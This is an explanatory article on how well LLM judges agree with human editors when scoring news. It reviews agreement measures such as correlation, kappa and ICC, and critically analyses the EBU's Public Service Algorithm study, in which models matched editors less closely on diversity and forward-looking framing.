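# Why LLM judges agree with people less on diversity and forward-looking framing than on structural criteria

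## LLM judges and how their agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores a text against a written criterion. The prompt contains the text, a description of the quality to look for and a scale, such as 1 to 5. The model returns a score, usually with a short rationale. How closely these scores match those of human readers depends on the quality being scored. In a 2025 study of news texts by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, the models' scores followed editors' scores well on in-depth analysis and cross-border relevance, but less well on diversity and forward-looking framing.

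### What a judge does

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe a judge as a function that takes the item, the criterion, the type of evaluation (one text at a time, two side by side, or a whole list) and sometimes a reference answer. Depending on the prompt, it can return a score or ranking, an explanation, and suggestions for improving the text. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 collections of human ratings. Where they could, they gave the models the instructions the human raters had received, plus an instruction not to explain the answer.

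The rubric, meaning the definition of a criterion and the instructions for scoring it, varies widely between papers. Chehbouni and colleagues compared papers that checked how well judges score fluency using SummEval, a standard collection of text summaries that people rated from 1 to 5. One paper gave its judge no definition of fluency, another made up its own, and the scales included 1 to 3, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. A judge's score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

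Researchers first used LLM judges to grade the output of other language models, and now also use them to supply feedback during training and to label data. Chehbouni and colleagues question four beliefs behind these uses: that models can stand in for human judgement, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they cost less than people. The first belief matters most here, and researchers usually test it by measuring agreement between models and human raters.

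### Stated and implied features

Consider an invented news item:

The council voted on Tuesday to close the Harbour Street clinic in March. Councillor Anna Reyes said the closure will save 400,000 euros a year. Patients will have to take two buses to the hospital in Northfield. When the council closed the Mill Lane library, it saved half of what it had promised.

The named source, the sum of money and the two buses are stated features, meaning that a reader can point to the words that express them. The item also has implied features, which a reader has to infer from context, background knowledge or the writer's likely intent. One is that the saving may again fall short. No sentence predicts this, but there is little other reason to include the last one. Another is that the closure will be hardest on patients who are frail or have no car, which a reader can infer only with some knowledge of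 who visits clinics and who rides buses. An editor might credit the item for looking ahead and for considering people the news often leaves out. A rater who searched for explicit forecasts and named social groups would find no groups, and the only forecast would be one official's promise.

The distinction is much older than language models. Content analysis, the social-science method of turning texts into countable codes, separates manifest content, which is on the surface, from latent content, which a coder has to interpret. Bernard Berelson's 1952 definition limited the method to manifest content. Later writers included latent content and divided it into patterns that coders piece together from cues in the text and meanings that coders supply largely from their own judgement.

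*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) applies the idea to language models through a story about a robot and a boy who find a cave inscription about three people, a closing stone and a last breath. The robot takes it for a warning because the words are about death. The boy has learned that a warning is meant to turn readers back, while a consecration is meant to have them carry the dead with them. Nothing in the inscription turns the reader back, so he reads it as a consecration. Both have read every word, but their readings differ because of a relation across the whole text that no single phrase contains.

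The terms "structural", "abstract", "subjective" and "implied" mean different things, though this literature uses them almost as synonyms. A structural criterion is one that raters judge mostly from features visible in the text, such as named sources. An abstract criterion takes interpretation to apply. A criterion is subjective when competent readers can disagree and no fact would settle who is right. "Implied" describes a feature of a text, not a criterion.

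Whether a text only implies something is a separate question from whether readers disagree about it. The news item only implies that the Harbour Street clinic is still open, but no two readers would dispute it. Readers can also disagree when nothing is left implied. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed ratings in which nine computer science students scored 124 short pieces of program code for readability. Everything they needed was on the screen, but their agreement was only 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Labels can also be a matter of convention. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) counts the detection of hallucinations (made-up claims in a model's answer) as a subjective criterion, although whether a claim is made up can often be checked. The broadcasters' study classes in-depth analysis as structural,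 although judging depth surely takes some interpretation. A finding that judges do worse on "subjective" criteria may therefore have little to do with implied features.

### Ranking errors and under-rating

There is no single agreed way to measure agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists nine measures in common use in medicine alone. Pearson's correlation, written r, is the usual starting point for numerical scores. For paired scores x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ,

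r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the points (x, y) lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's ρ, which many studies prefer, is the same calculation on ranks. Because the formula subtracts each rater's own average, a constant difference between two raters does not affect r. Five invented articles, scored from 0 to 10, illustrate this. The reference score is the human score, which here is the average of several editors' scores.

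| Article | Reference score | Strict judge | Erratic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| E | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 7 |

The strict judge ranks the articles in exactly the editors' order, so its correlation with them is 1, but it scores every article two points too low. This is under-rating, which means scoring below the reference on average, whether or not the order is right. The erratic judge has the correct average, but its correlation of −0.1 makes its ranking useless. Both judges miss by an average of two points per article, so the size of their errors alone can't distinguish them. Adding two points to every score would fully correct the strict judge, but no adjustment that simple would correct the erratic one.

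Which fault matters depends on how a newsroom uses the judge. A newsroom can use the strict judge as it stands to find its best article, but not to apply a pass mark of 6, because it would reject articles B and C, which the editors would pass.

An LLM judge can rank models well while scoring individual answers poorly. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), judges marked trivia answers from nine language models as correct or incorrect. Mistral 7B, a small model, reached only 66 on a chance-corrected scale where 100 is perfect agreement with people, yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A high correlation with human scores does not guarantee good scoring. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also passed a test of whether their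 item-by-item agreement resembled that of a human.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and Jaccard overlap

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same score. It is misleading when most items get the same score. Suppose an editor and a judge each mark ten of 100 articles as forward-looking, but only two articles are on both lists. They agree on those two and on the 82 that neither marked, so their agreement is 84%. Yet the judge missed eight of the editor's ten, and a program that always answered "no" would agree with the editor on 90% of the articles.

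Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each label. In the example, p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. The program that always answers "no" gets a kappa of 0. If the editor and judge had each used the two labels equally often, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

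*Reliability without Validity* (2026) shows how much correcting for chance lowers agreement scores. For each of the 21 judges it tests on MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbot answers, raw agreement is 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. A judge with 85% raw agreement on that test has a kappa of about 0.48, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 71% of the items.

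*High Agreement and High Prevalence* shows that kappa falls as one label becomes dominant, even when the raters' accuracy stays the same. The effect becomes evident once that label covers more than about 60% of items. A low kappa on a quality that few texts have is therefore weak evidence of bad judging, and the raw counts help in interpreting it. Because Cohen's kappa has theoretical problems, Thakur and colleagues replaced it with Scott's π, a closely related measure. Krippendorff's α, another related measure, handles several raters and ordered scales.

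Jaccard overlap suits tasks where raters can attach several labels to one text, such as every theme they find in it. It divides the number of labels that both raters chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If an editor marks climate, jobs and migration, and a judge marks climate, jobs, energy and budget, they share two of five labels, an overlap of 0.4. Labels that neither rater chose do not count, so a long list of irrelevant themes cannot inflate the figure.

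### The reliability of a panel's average

Reference scores usually come from a panel, and a panel's average can be trustworthy or not. The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses this as a ratio. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define it in general terms as the variance of interest, here the real differences between texts, divided by that variance plus all the unwanted variance from raters and noise. There are several versions. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six, and ICC(2,k) is the version for the case where the same k raters, a sample from a larger pool, score every text and the researcher uses their average:

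ICC(2,k) = (BMS − EMS) / [BMS + (JMS − EMS) / n]

The number of texts is n. The other terms are mean squares from an analysis of variance. BMS measures variation between texts, JMS measures variation between raters, and EMS measures the remaining variation. In Shrout and Fleiss's worked example, four raters score six targets, with BMS = 11.24, JMS = 32.49 and EMS = 1.02. The formula gives 10.22 / 16.49, or 0.62. The corresponding value for a single rater, ICC(2,1), is 0.29.

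Both numbers describe the same 24 ratings. Averaging cancels some of the raters' individual quirks, so the mean score is more reliable than a single rater's score. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of m raters has reliability mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where ρ is the reliability of one rater. According to the manual page for Stata's *icc* command, averaging 44 raters with a reliability of only 0.17 each would give a reliability of 0.9. A high ICC(2,k) therefore doesn't show that individual raters agree with one another, though readers often assume it does.

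The ICC can also reveal under-rating. ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) measure absolute agreement, so they fall when one rater is stricter than another, while consistency versions ignore constant differences between raters. In Shrout and Fleiss's data, the single-rater ICC is 0.71 for consistency and 0.29 for absolute agreement, and Liljequist and colleagues treat such a gap as a sign of systematic bias. When the strict judge in the table above is compared with the reference scores, consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.56.

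### The human ceiling

These figures mean little without the human ceiling, which is the agreement that people reach with one another on the same items. If two editors agree only moderately about diversity, a judge that agrees moderately with them may be doing as well as a person could. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated the ceiling for many of their datasets by comparing single raters with the pooled ratings. GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.63 on English-to-German translation, where the ceiling was 0.81, and 0.59 on a set of news summaries, where the ceiling was 0.62. The result on the summaries is better, despite the lower correlation, because it is closer to the ceiling.

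Comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another is fair only if both are measured against the same target. Many studies correlate the judge with a panel's average score but correlate the panel's members with one another in pairs. The average is less noisy than one person's scores, which favors the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this effect using answers to everyday questions in Indian languages, each scored by three people. On task quality, judges correlated 0.418 with individual raters, and the raters correlated 0.474 with one another. The same judges correlated 0.519 with the average of all three raters, so they seemed to agree with people more than people agreed with one another.

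That rise is expected from averaging. If raters' scores have the same variance and correlate ρ with one another, moving from one rater to the average of k raters multiplies a judge's correlation by √(k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]). With k = 3 and ρ = 0.474, the factor is 1.24, which raises the judge's correlation from 0.418 to 0.519. The correlation for a fourth human rater, no better than the other three, would rise by the same factor to about 0.59 and remain higher than the judge's.

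*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) still makes the unequal comparison. It reports a correlation of 0.715 between a judge and the average of 16 experts, well above the typical correlation between two experts, and concludes that the judge follows the group more consistently than one expert follows another. That may be true, but it does not show that the judge follows the group more closely than an expert does. An expert who correlated just 0.40 with each colleague would correlate about 0.60 with the average of the other 15.

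Researchers can compare an LLM judge fairly with human raters by holding out one person at a time and scoring both that person and the judge against the rest of the panel. He and colleagues did this for three collections of ratings from software engineering. The best judges from the original studies all scored below the held-out human overall. Some still seemed to do better than people on the items people disagreed about most, but this can be an artefact of how the items were chosen. Selecting items because a panel disagreed about them makes that panel's agreement a low benchmark. When He and colleagues put a held-out human in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, the human showed the same apparent advantage. They also doubt that a subjective criterion has one true rating. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a formal procedure for deciding whether a model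 may replace human raters, using only a modest set of human-rated examples. In its trials on ten datasets, models sometimes qualified.

The ceiling on agreement also depends on which people do the rating. SummEval has ratings of the same 1,600 summaries from three experts and five crowdworkers. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that one judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, which suggests they weren't simply careless, and the experts' ratings predicted those averages no better than the judge's scores did. The two groups seem to have rated different qualities under the same names.

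People can also agree with a judge because both make the same mistake. Pita recounts an experiment by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored the romantic attraction. Their scores correlated 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only about 0.12 with whether the daters went on to exchange contact details. Both took negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

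## The European news study that reported the pattern

In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) tested whether language models could score news articles as public-service editors do. Ahmad Mel is technical lead of A European Perspective, the news exchange of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), and Sebastien Noir is the EBU's head of software engineering. They were testing a system that their own organisation hoped to use.

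Public broadcasters use the exchange to republish one another's stories. About 2,000 new stories arrive each day, and automated systems for choosing among them often favor the ones that get clicks. The broadcasters wanted a system that favored public-service values instead. In *Innovation in Digital News*, Jiménez and López Garrido trace the idea to a partnership between Swedish Radio and France Télévisions, which planned to build on values that the EBU's members had agreed on in 2012.

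A committee of mostly senior editors began drafting the four criteria in 2022. The plan was for a model to score every incoming article on each criterion, and for editors to apply a threshold to the scores when choosing what readers see. A model that under-rated articles would keep good stories below the threshold.

### Articles, editors and models

Mel and Noir drew 30 articles at random from the exchange, covering several broadcasters and a range of topics. The models read English translations, which a person had checked. The paper does not make clear whether the editors read the translations or the originals.

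A panel of experienced editors at the participating broadcasters provided the human scores after attending a briefing. Of the 30 editors recruited, 27 took part, and many of them left articles unrated, so the completion rate was 68.9%. A core group rated nearly all the articles, but one editor rated only four, another rated three, and another gave a single rating.

The eight models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large and the smaller Mistral NeMo, Cohere's Command R+, Qwen 2.5 72B and WizardLM-2 8×22B. All date from 2024, and much stronger models have since appeared. Each criterion had its own prompt, which asked for a rationale before the score because models tend to answer better when they reason first.

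Editors and models both scored from 0 to 5, using a guide that awards one point for each listed feature. Mel and Noir gave the editors short definitions, reasoning that experienced journalists could apply them with their own judgement, but gave the models longer versions with examples. The short definitions appear below in paraphrase, with two figures that describe the editors' scores.

| Criterion | Short definition | Reliability of the editors' average, ICC(2,k) | Share of editors' scores that were 0 |
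|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | Fact-based expert analysis that helps audiences understand important issues or events | 0.942 | Not stated |
| Cross-border relevance | A universal aspect that matters to a wider European audience | 0.891 | 38.7% |
| Diversity | Under-reported communities, with new voices and perspectives | 0.791 | 55.1% |
| Forward looking | Innovative and constructive approaches to universal problems | 0.747 | 46.7% |

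The names of the last two criteria are broader than their definitions. A story is "forward looking" if it presents constructive responses to a problem. A well-sourced forecast of worsening drought would earn little credit unless the story described what someone was doing about it, and the editors' guide excludes stories about politicians' proposals that lack detail. "Diversity" concerns communities that the news tends to neglect, so a story that quoted five economists with five different opinions would not qualify.

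### How the editors scored

The editors' average scores were most reliable on in-depth analysis and least reliable on forward looking. On the scale that Mel and Noir adopt, an ICC above 0.9 is excellent, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, so reliability on forward looking was just short of good.

These figures are panel averages, and individual editors differed much more. The highest and lowest scores for an article were typically about two points apart, and scores varied more on diversity and forward looking than on the other criteria. Some editors were also much stricter than others. One averaged 0.18 on diversity, while another averaged 3.2. Because few editors rated every article, an article's average could depend partly on whether strict or lenient editors had rated it.

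The missing ratings also complicate the ICC, which requires every rater to score every item. Mel and Noir therefore left out editors who had rated too few articles, and sometimes articles as well. They do not report how many editors remained for each criterion. Readers need that number, k, to calculate the reliability of a single editor from the reliability of the average.

The editors gave 0 more often than any other score on every criterion except in-depth analysis, where scores clustered between 1 and 3. More than half of the diversity scores were 0, so exact matches between editors and models would be weak evidence that a model could recognise diversity.

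### What the study concluded about the models

Most of the paper's conclusions are favorable to the models. Mel and Noir describe the contrast between criteria cautiously and in only a few sentences. They write that the models matched editors more closely on "well-defined, structural traits" (in-depth analysis and cross-border relevance). They found "slightly greater divergence" on "more abstract or subjective traits" (diversity and forward looking).

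Mel and Noir suggest that the models did worse on diversity and forward-looking framing because they miss features that are only implied. The models often scored diversity lower than the editors did, which "may indicate" that they have difficulty with implicit signs of it, such as underrepresented voices or geographic spread. On forward-looking framing, the models' scores varied and some were consistently low, which suggests to Mel and Noir that models have trouble detecting speculative or future-oriented framing "unless overtly stated".

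Mel and Noir did not sort the articles by whether their diversity or forward-looking content was stated or implied, so we can't tell whether the models' low scores fell mainly on articles where it was implied. The models' written rationales might have shown what the models overlooked, but Mel and Noir leave analyzing them to future work.

The explanations also fit the criteria poorly. The forward-looking criterion does not reward speculation about the future, so a model that gave it no credit would be following its instructions. The definition of diversity does not include geographic spread either. If editors gave points for these qualities anyway, they and the models were applying different criteria, which is a separate problem from models missing what a text implies.

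Mel and Noir mention other possible causes when discussing the study's limits. Translation into English may have removed cultural and political nuances, particularly ones that matter for diversity and cross-border relevance. They also note that disagreement among editors limits how closely any model can match them. They do not estimate how much each cause contributed.

### The missing agreement figures

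A measure of agreement between editors and models on each criterion, such as a correlation, would be the most direct evidence for the contrast. The introduction describes a correlation analysis, but the results give no correlation for any criterion. They also give no figures on whether a model gives the same article the same score when asked again, which the introduction lists among the things the study investigated.

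Mel and Noir cite a set of plots. Each article has a box showing the spread of the editors' scores, with the eight models' scores marked as colored dots. The plots cover 30 articles and four criteria, so there are 960 dots if every model scored everything. It is difficult to judge by eye whether the dots lie "slightly" further from the boxes on one criterion than on another, and "divergence" could mean either that the models under-rated the articles or that they ranked them poorly.

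The published numbers do establish one case of under-rating, in which Command R+ was much stricter than the editors on forward looking. It averaged 0.14, or about four points across 30 articles, so it must have given nearly all of them 0. On the same criterion, 53.3% of the editors' scores were above 0, and because the guide awards whole points, their average was at least 0.53. Command R+'s average of 0.54 on diversity does not establish under-rating, because the editors' average there could have been as low as 0.45.

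Mel and Noir also compare how often editors and models used each score, and this comparison points to a different pattern. For both groups, 0 was almost always the most common score on diversity and forward looking, which Mel and Noir call a "shared alignment". They report "the most significant variations" on cross-border relevance, one of the two criteria on which the models supposedly did well. Some models were considerably more lenient on it than the editors, and others were stricter.

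The two findings can both be true. A comparison of score distributions ignores which article received which score, so a model could give the right number of zeros to the wrong articles. A model could also score cross-border relevance too generously and still rank the articles correctly. The paper does not report the figures needed to tell whether either happened. It gives stronger evidence that models do well on in-depth analysis, where their scores resembled the editors' in both comparisons, than that they do well on cross-border relevance.

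### The top-five rankings

The paper's only numerical measures of agreement between editors and models come from a ranking exercise. Mel and Noir averaged the editors' scores for each article and compared the five highest-scoring articles with each model's top five.

They used two measures. Precision@5 is the share of a model's five articles that are also in the editors' five. NDCG@5, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, also takes account of order:

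DCG@5 = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for positions i = 1 to 5

Here relᵢ is the editors' average score for the article that the model put in position i. The first article's score counts in full, the second is multiplied by about 0.63, and the fifth by about 0.39. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

| Model | Articles shared with the editors' top five | Precision@5 as published | NDCG@5 |
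|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.950 |
| Mistral NeMo | 4 | 0.75 | 0.942 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.60 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 0.60 | 0.907 |
| Command R+ | 2 | 0.40 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 0.60 | 0.812 |
| WizardLM-2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.655 |
| Mistral Large | 2 | 0.40 | 0.512 |

The published precision of 0.75 for the two best models, Qwen and Mistral NeMo, is impossible, because a share of five articles must be a multiple of 0.2. The paper's article lists show that each model chose four of the editors' five, so the correct figure is 0.80. Both models' first four articles were the editors' first four in a different order. The other six precision figures match the lists.

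Five articles picked at random from 30 would include an average of 0.83 articles from the editors' list. They would include at least four less than 0.1% of the time, at least three about 2% of the time, and at least two about 18% of the time. The better models were therefore clearly doing more than guessing, but the evidence is weaker for the three models that shared only two articles with the editors.

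Command R+ ranked the editors' two favorite articles first and second, despite its very low scores on forward looking. Mistral Large also chose two articles that the editors chose, but it ranked them fourth and fifth, so its NDCG is much lower.

The models also agreed with one another on some choices. Six of the eight put Article 28 in their top five, although the editors did not. Only WizardLM-2 chose Article 01, which the editors ranked fifth. The paper does not give the editors' ranking for Article 28. They may have placed it sixth, which would make the difference trivial.

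None of this helps to compare the criteria, because the rankings pool all four. When scores are averaged, criteria on which articles differ widely affect the ranking more than criteria on which most articles score close to 0. Suppose the articles' averages ranged from 0 to 5 on in-depth analysis but only from 0 to 1 on diversity. A judge that gave every article 0 for diversity could still produce nearly the same top five as the editors. Qwen and Mistral NeMo could therefore have scored highly whether they judged diversity well or badly.

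### Other errors in the paper

The paper's introduction gives the number of editors' ratings as "over 4000". Thirty editors scoring 30 articles on four criteria could have produced at most 3,600 ratings, and the 27 who took part at most 3,240. The real number was probably between 2,100 and 2,500. The editors gave 293 zeros on diversity, which was 55.1% of their diversity scores, so there were about 532 diversity ratings. If the other criteria had as many, the total was roughly 2,100. The completion rate of 68.9% implies 2,480 ratings if it refers to all 30 editors and 2,232 if it refers to the 27. Adding 960 scores from the models would still leave the total well below 4,000.

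The introduction also gives the scoring scale as 1 to 5, but it ran from 0 to 5, since the scoring guide has five points to award and the most common score on three of the four criteria was 0. Mel and Noir call the ICC of 0.791 for diversity "moderate", but it is "good" on the scale they adopt. The ICC for cross-border relevance, 0.891, falls in the same band, so calling the diversity figure moderate exaggerates the contrast between the two.

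The printed formula for ICC(2,k) has an extra term in its denominator, (k − 1)/n times the error mean square. In Shrout and Fleiss's worked example, this term would lower the result from 0.62 to 0.60. The extra term probably did not affect the published ICCs, because Mel and Noir calculated them with an existing software package.

These errors make the contrast between criteria harder to accept, because it rests on the authors' reading of their own plots, with no numbers that others could check. They do not show that the contrast is false.

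### How the broadcasters use the scores

The system is first being used on YEP News, a public website that gathers stories from European public broadcasters and translates them into five languages. The EBU announced the site's launch in March 2025 in its *YEP News* (2025) and said that people would oversee the AI's selection of stories. Later that month, 20 journalists met in Aarhus, Denmark, for a workshop on AI in news curation. According to EBU's *AI-assisted news production and curation in the spotlight at editors’ workshop* (2025), the team used the workshop to consult editors about developing the algorithm.

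YEP News' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)* describes how a model scores every article in the broadcasters' shared news hub from 0 to 5 on each criterion. Editors can see which stories rank highly, read the criteria behind the scores and change a score they disagree with. Their corrections are supposed to improve the system over time. The broadcasters were also testing the scores as a way to preselect stories for the website from the thousands that arrive each day.

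Editors can correct scores, which reduces the harm from bad ones, but this probably helps more with scores that are too high than with scores that are too low. An editor who looks through the highest-ranked stories will notice one that does not belong there, but may never see a story that deserved a 4 for diversity and received a 0. If models do under-rate diversity, these corrections would mostly miss the problem. Editors could find under-rated stories by regularly checking a random sample of low-scoring ones, though the public descriptions of the system do not mention this.

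YEP News' *Aggregator Editorial Framework* (2024) gives prominence to stories that a person has supervised and describes algorithms as supplementing editors rather than replacing them. A separate system, the Constructive News Algorithm, also helps choose stories for one of the site's collections. YEP News says it scores how well a story offers solutions, includes diverse perspectives and supports democratic dialogue, so it overlaps with the two criteria on which the language models reportedly did worse. The system was trained on thousands of articles rated by journalism experts, and YEP News gives its accuracy as about 88%. That figure cannot be compared with the language models' results because it comes from a different task and measure.

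### What the published ratings could show

Nobody seems to have published a follow-up study or repeated the test with 2026 models, so how current models would score these articles is unknown. An EBU session in May 2026 was still billed as introducing "the idea of" a Public Service Algorithm, according to its programme, EBU's *Shaping AI in Public Service Media* (2026).

An analyst could use the existing ratings to answer much of what the paper leaves open. Mel and Noir link to a public dataset that they describe as containing the rated articles, anonymised scores from editors and models, and traffic data for scored articles on YEP News. The analyst could calculate a rank correlation between each model's scores and the editors' average on each criterion, which would give 32 correlations in place of the plots. The average difference between a model's scores and the editors' would separately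 show any under-rating. Comparing each editor with the average of the others would give a fair estimate of the human ceiling. A top-five list for each criterion would show whether the success of Qwen and Mistral NeMo extended to diversity.

Because so many scores were 0, splitting the comparison into two steps would also help. The first could measure whether a model and the editors agreed on which articles had any forward-looking content, using kappa to correct for chance. The second could compare scores only among the articles that the editors had scored above 0. This would help distinguish a model that reliably detects such content but gives it too few points from one that fails to detect it.

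Thirty articles would still leave a lot of uncertainty. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.8 measured on 30 articles has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.90, and a correlation of 0.6 has one from about 0.31 to 0.79. A difference between 0.8 for in-depth analysis and 0.6 for diversity could therefore be partly or wholly due to the choice of articles. Averaging across all eight models would not remove this uncertainty, because they all scored the same 30 articles.

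The same articles could be used for a first test of the proposed explanation. People who had not seen the scores could mark whether each article stated its diversity or forward-looking content outright or only implied it. If the explanation is right, the models' scores should fall furthest below the editors' where the content is only implied. If the gap were just as large for articles that named a neglected community and quoted its members, it would need a different explanation.

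## How scoring rules and noisy ratings can produce the gap

A model could notice everything an article implies and still disagree with the editors' average score. The checklist might give points for different features than the editors did. The editors' average might be too noisy for any judge to match closely. Zero is the most common score on three of the four criteria, which distorts averages and correlations. Some articles might also deserve different scores under different readings of the instructions. Any of these could make the models look worse on diversity or forward looking than on in-depth analysis.

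### What the checklist counts

Mel and Noir print their scoring guides in an appendix. Each criterion has a guide for editors, a longer guide for models, and a checklist of five features worth one point each. Three of the checklists, in paraphrase, are:

| In-depth analysis | Diversity | Forward looking |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable facts | Focus on an ethnic or linguistic minority | How someone will engage with the issue |
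| Essential details | Focus on a disadvantaged age group or a disability | Details of a constructive approach |
| An expert voice | Focus on a gender or sexual minority | Details of an innovative response to a challenge such as climate change |
| At least two sources, all named | A personal view or testimony | A way to improve everyday life |
| Broader insights | Details of the group's vulnerability or the impact on it | Enough background to give context |

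One good analysis can earn all five points for depth, because the features that earn them tend to occur together. Three of the five diversity points are for different kinds of group, and few stories focus on more than one. Suppose a story about Sami reindeer herders losing pasture to wind farms quotes them at length and explains what the loss means for them. It earns one point each for the minority, the testimony and the impact, so it scores 3 out of 5. To earn the other two points, it would also have to focus on the other two kinds of group, such as elderly people and gay people.

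Stories about some neglected communities can't earn a group point. People who sleep rough are vulnerable and the news often ignores them, but homelessness is not on the list, so an equally good story about them scores 2.

An editor might score these stories quite differently. YEP News sums up the diversity criterion for the public as "does it amplify voices we don't often hear from?", on a scale from "not at all" to "very strong". An editor with that question in mind could reasonably give the herders a 5. Four invented stories show what happens when one rater counts features and another gives an overall impression:

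| Story | Checklist score | Overall impression |
|---|---|---|
| Sami herders, with testimony and impact | 3 | 5 |
| People sleeping rough, with testimony and impact | 2 | 4 |
| Deaf pupils at a mainstream school, with testimony and impact | 3 | 4 |
| A budget debate that quotes the finance minister | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2.25 | 3.25 |

The finance minister earns a point because the models' guide counts any quoted opinion other than the author's as a personal view. A judge that applied the checklist perfectly would look a full point too strict on these stories. Its scores would still have a 0.90 correlation with the overall impressions, so the checklist mostly makes scores too low and has little effect on the ranking.

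### Where the two guides differ

The checklist does not limit forward-looking scores in the same way. A story about a city that cut heating bills by insulating its social housing could earn all five points. The wording of the guides might matter more here. Only the models' guide includes an instruction to exclude stories "considered negative or repetitive". This instruction appears in a sentence about improving everyday life, so it could apply to the whole story or just to that point. A grim report on a drought that ended with a successful irrigation scheme could score well under the editors' guide but poorly under the models' guide.

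Both guides exclude vague political proposals, but the models' guide also requires specific details of how people will act and solve the problem. This gave the models more reason than the editors had to discount speculative framing. Neither the checklist nor the short definition of diversity includes geographic spread.

The models' diversity guide also requires "specific mentions of how or why" a group is disadvantaged, but the editors' guide does not. A model could therefore have been following its instructions if it gave no credit to an article that only implied the disadvantage.

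However, stricter wording for the models did not always produce a visible gap. The models' guides for in-depth analysis and cross-border relevance award points for an expert journalist or original reporting, but not if the byline names only a news agency. The editors' guides have no such exclusion. If the sample contained many agency stories, the models should have rated them lower than the editors did on these two criteria, yet these are where Mel and Noir report the closest match. They do not report how many agency stories the sample contained.

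A more basic objection to the checklist explanation is that, according to the appendix, editors and models used the same point-by-point approach. If both simply counted features, the diversity checklist would have held down both sets of scores equally and produced no gap. The explanation works only if the editors relied more on their overall impressions than the models did.

At least some editors seem not to have rated articles by counting features. The short definitions didn't require it, and one editor's diversity ratings averaged 3.2, higher than the story about the Sami herders would score by that method. An editor who counted features would be unlikely to reach that average on randomly chosen news, unless they rated only a few unusual articles.

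The number of zeros also suggests that the editors first decided whether an article fitted the definition, and awarded points only if it did. Most news articles quote somebody and give some background, so if the editors had counted features mechanically, most articles would have earned at least one point for diversity and one for forward looking. The editors gave 0 for diversity more than half the time and for forward looking nearly half the time. Command R+ must have done something similar, because it gave nearly every article 0 for forward looking. The guides do not explain whether an article has to fit the definition before it can earn points, so one careful rater could give the budget debate a 0 and another could give it a 1.

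### How much noisy ratings lower a correlation

Random error in the editors' scores lowers their correlation with any judge, however good. Charles Spearman worked out the size of the effect in 1904:

r_observed = r_true × √(R_judge × R_editors)

Here r_true is the correlation the two sets of scores would have without random error, and each R is the reliability of one set. The highest expected correlation with the editors is √R_editors, which a perfect judge would reach with r_true = 1 and R_judge = 1.

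*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives the same limit differently. Its perfect predictor gives each item its expected average rating, without the noise of any particular panel. The variance of the actual averages is the variance of these ideal scores plus the variance of the noise. The predictor's correlation with the actual averages is the square root of the ideal scores' share of that total variance. For forward-looking framing, that share is 0.747 based on the editors' ICC, so the limit is 0.86. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives an equivalent limit, which rises with the number of raters.

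| Criterion | ICC(2,k) | Highest expected correlation for a perfect judge | Expected correlation for one editor, if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.942 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Cross-border relevance | 0.891 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Diversity | 0.791 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Forward looking | 0.747 | 0.86 | 0.41 |

Noise alone could therefore make a perfect judge look somewhat, but not dramatically, worse on forward looking than on depth. A judge with a true correlation of 0.8 on every criterion would have a measured correlation of 0.78 on depth and 0.69 on forward looking. If the published ratings instead gave correlations of 0.8 on depth and 0.6 on forward looking, dividing each by its limit would give 0.82 and 0.69, so noise would account for about a third of the difference.

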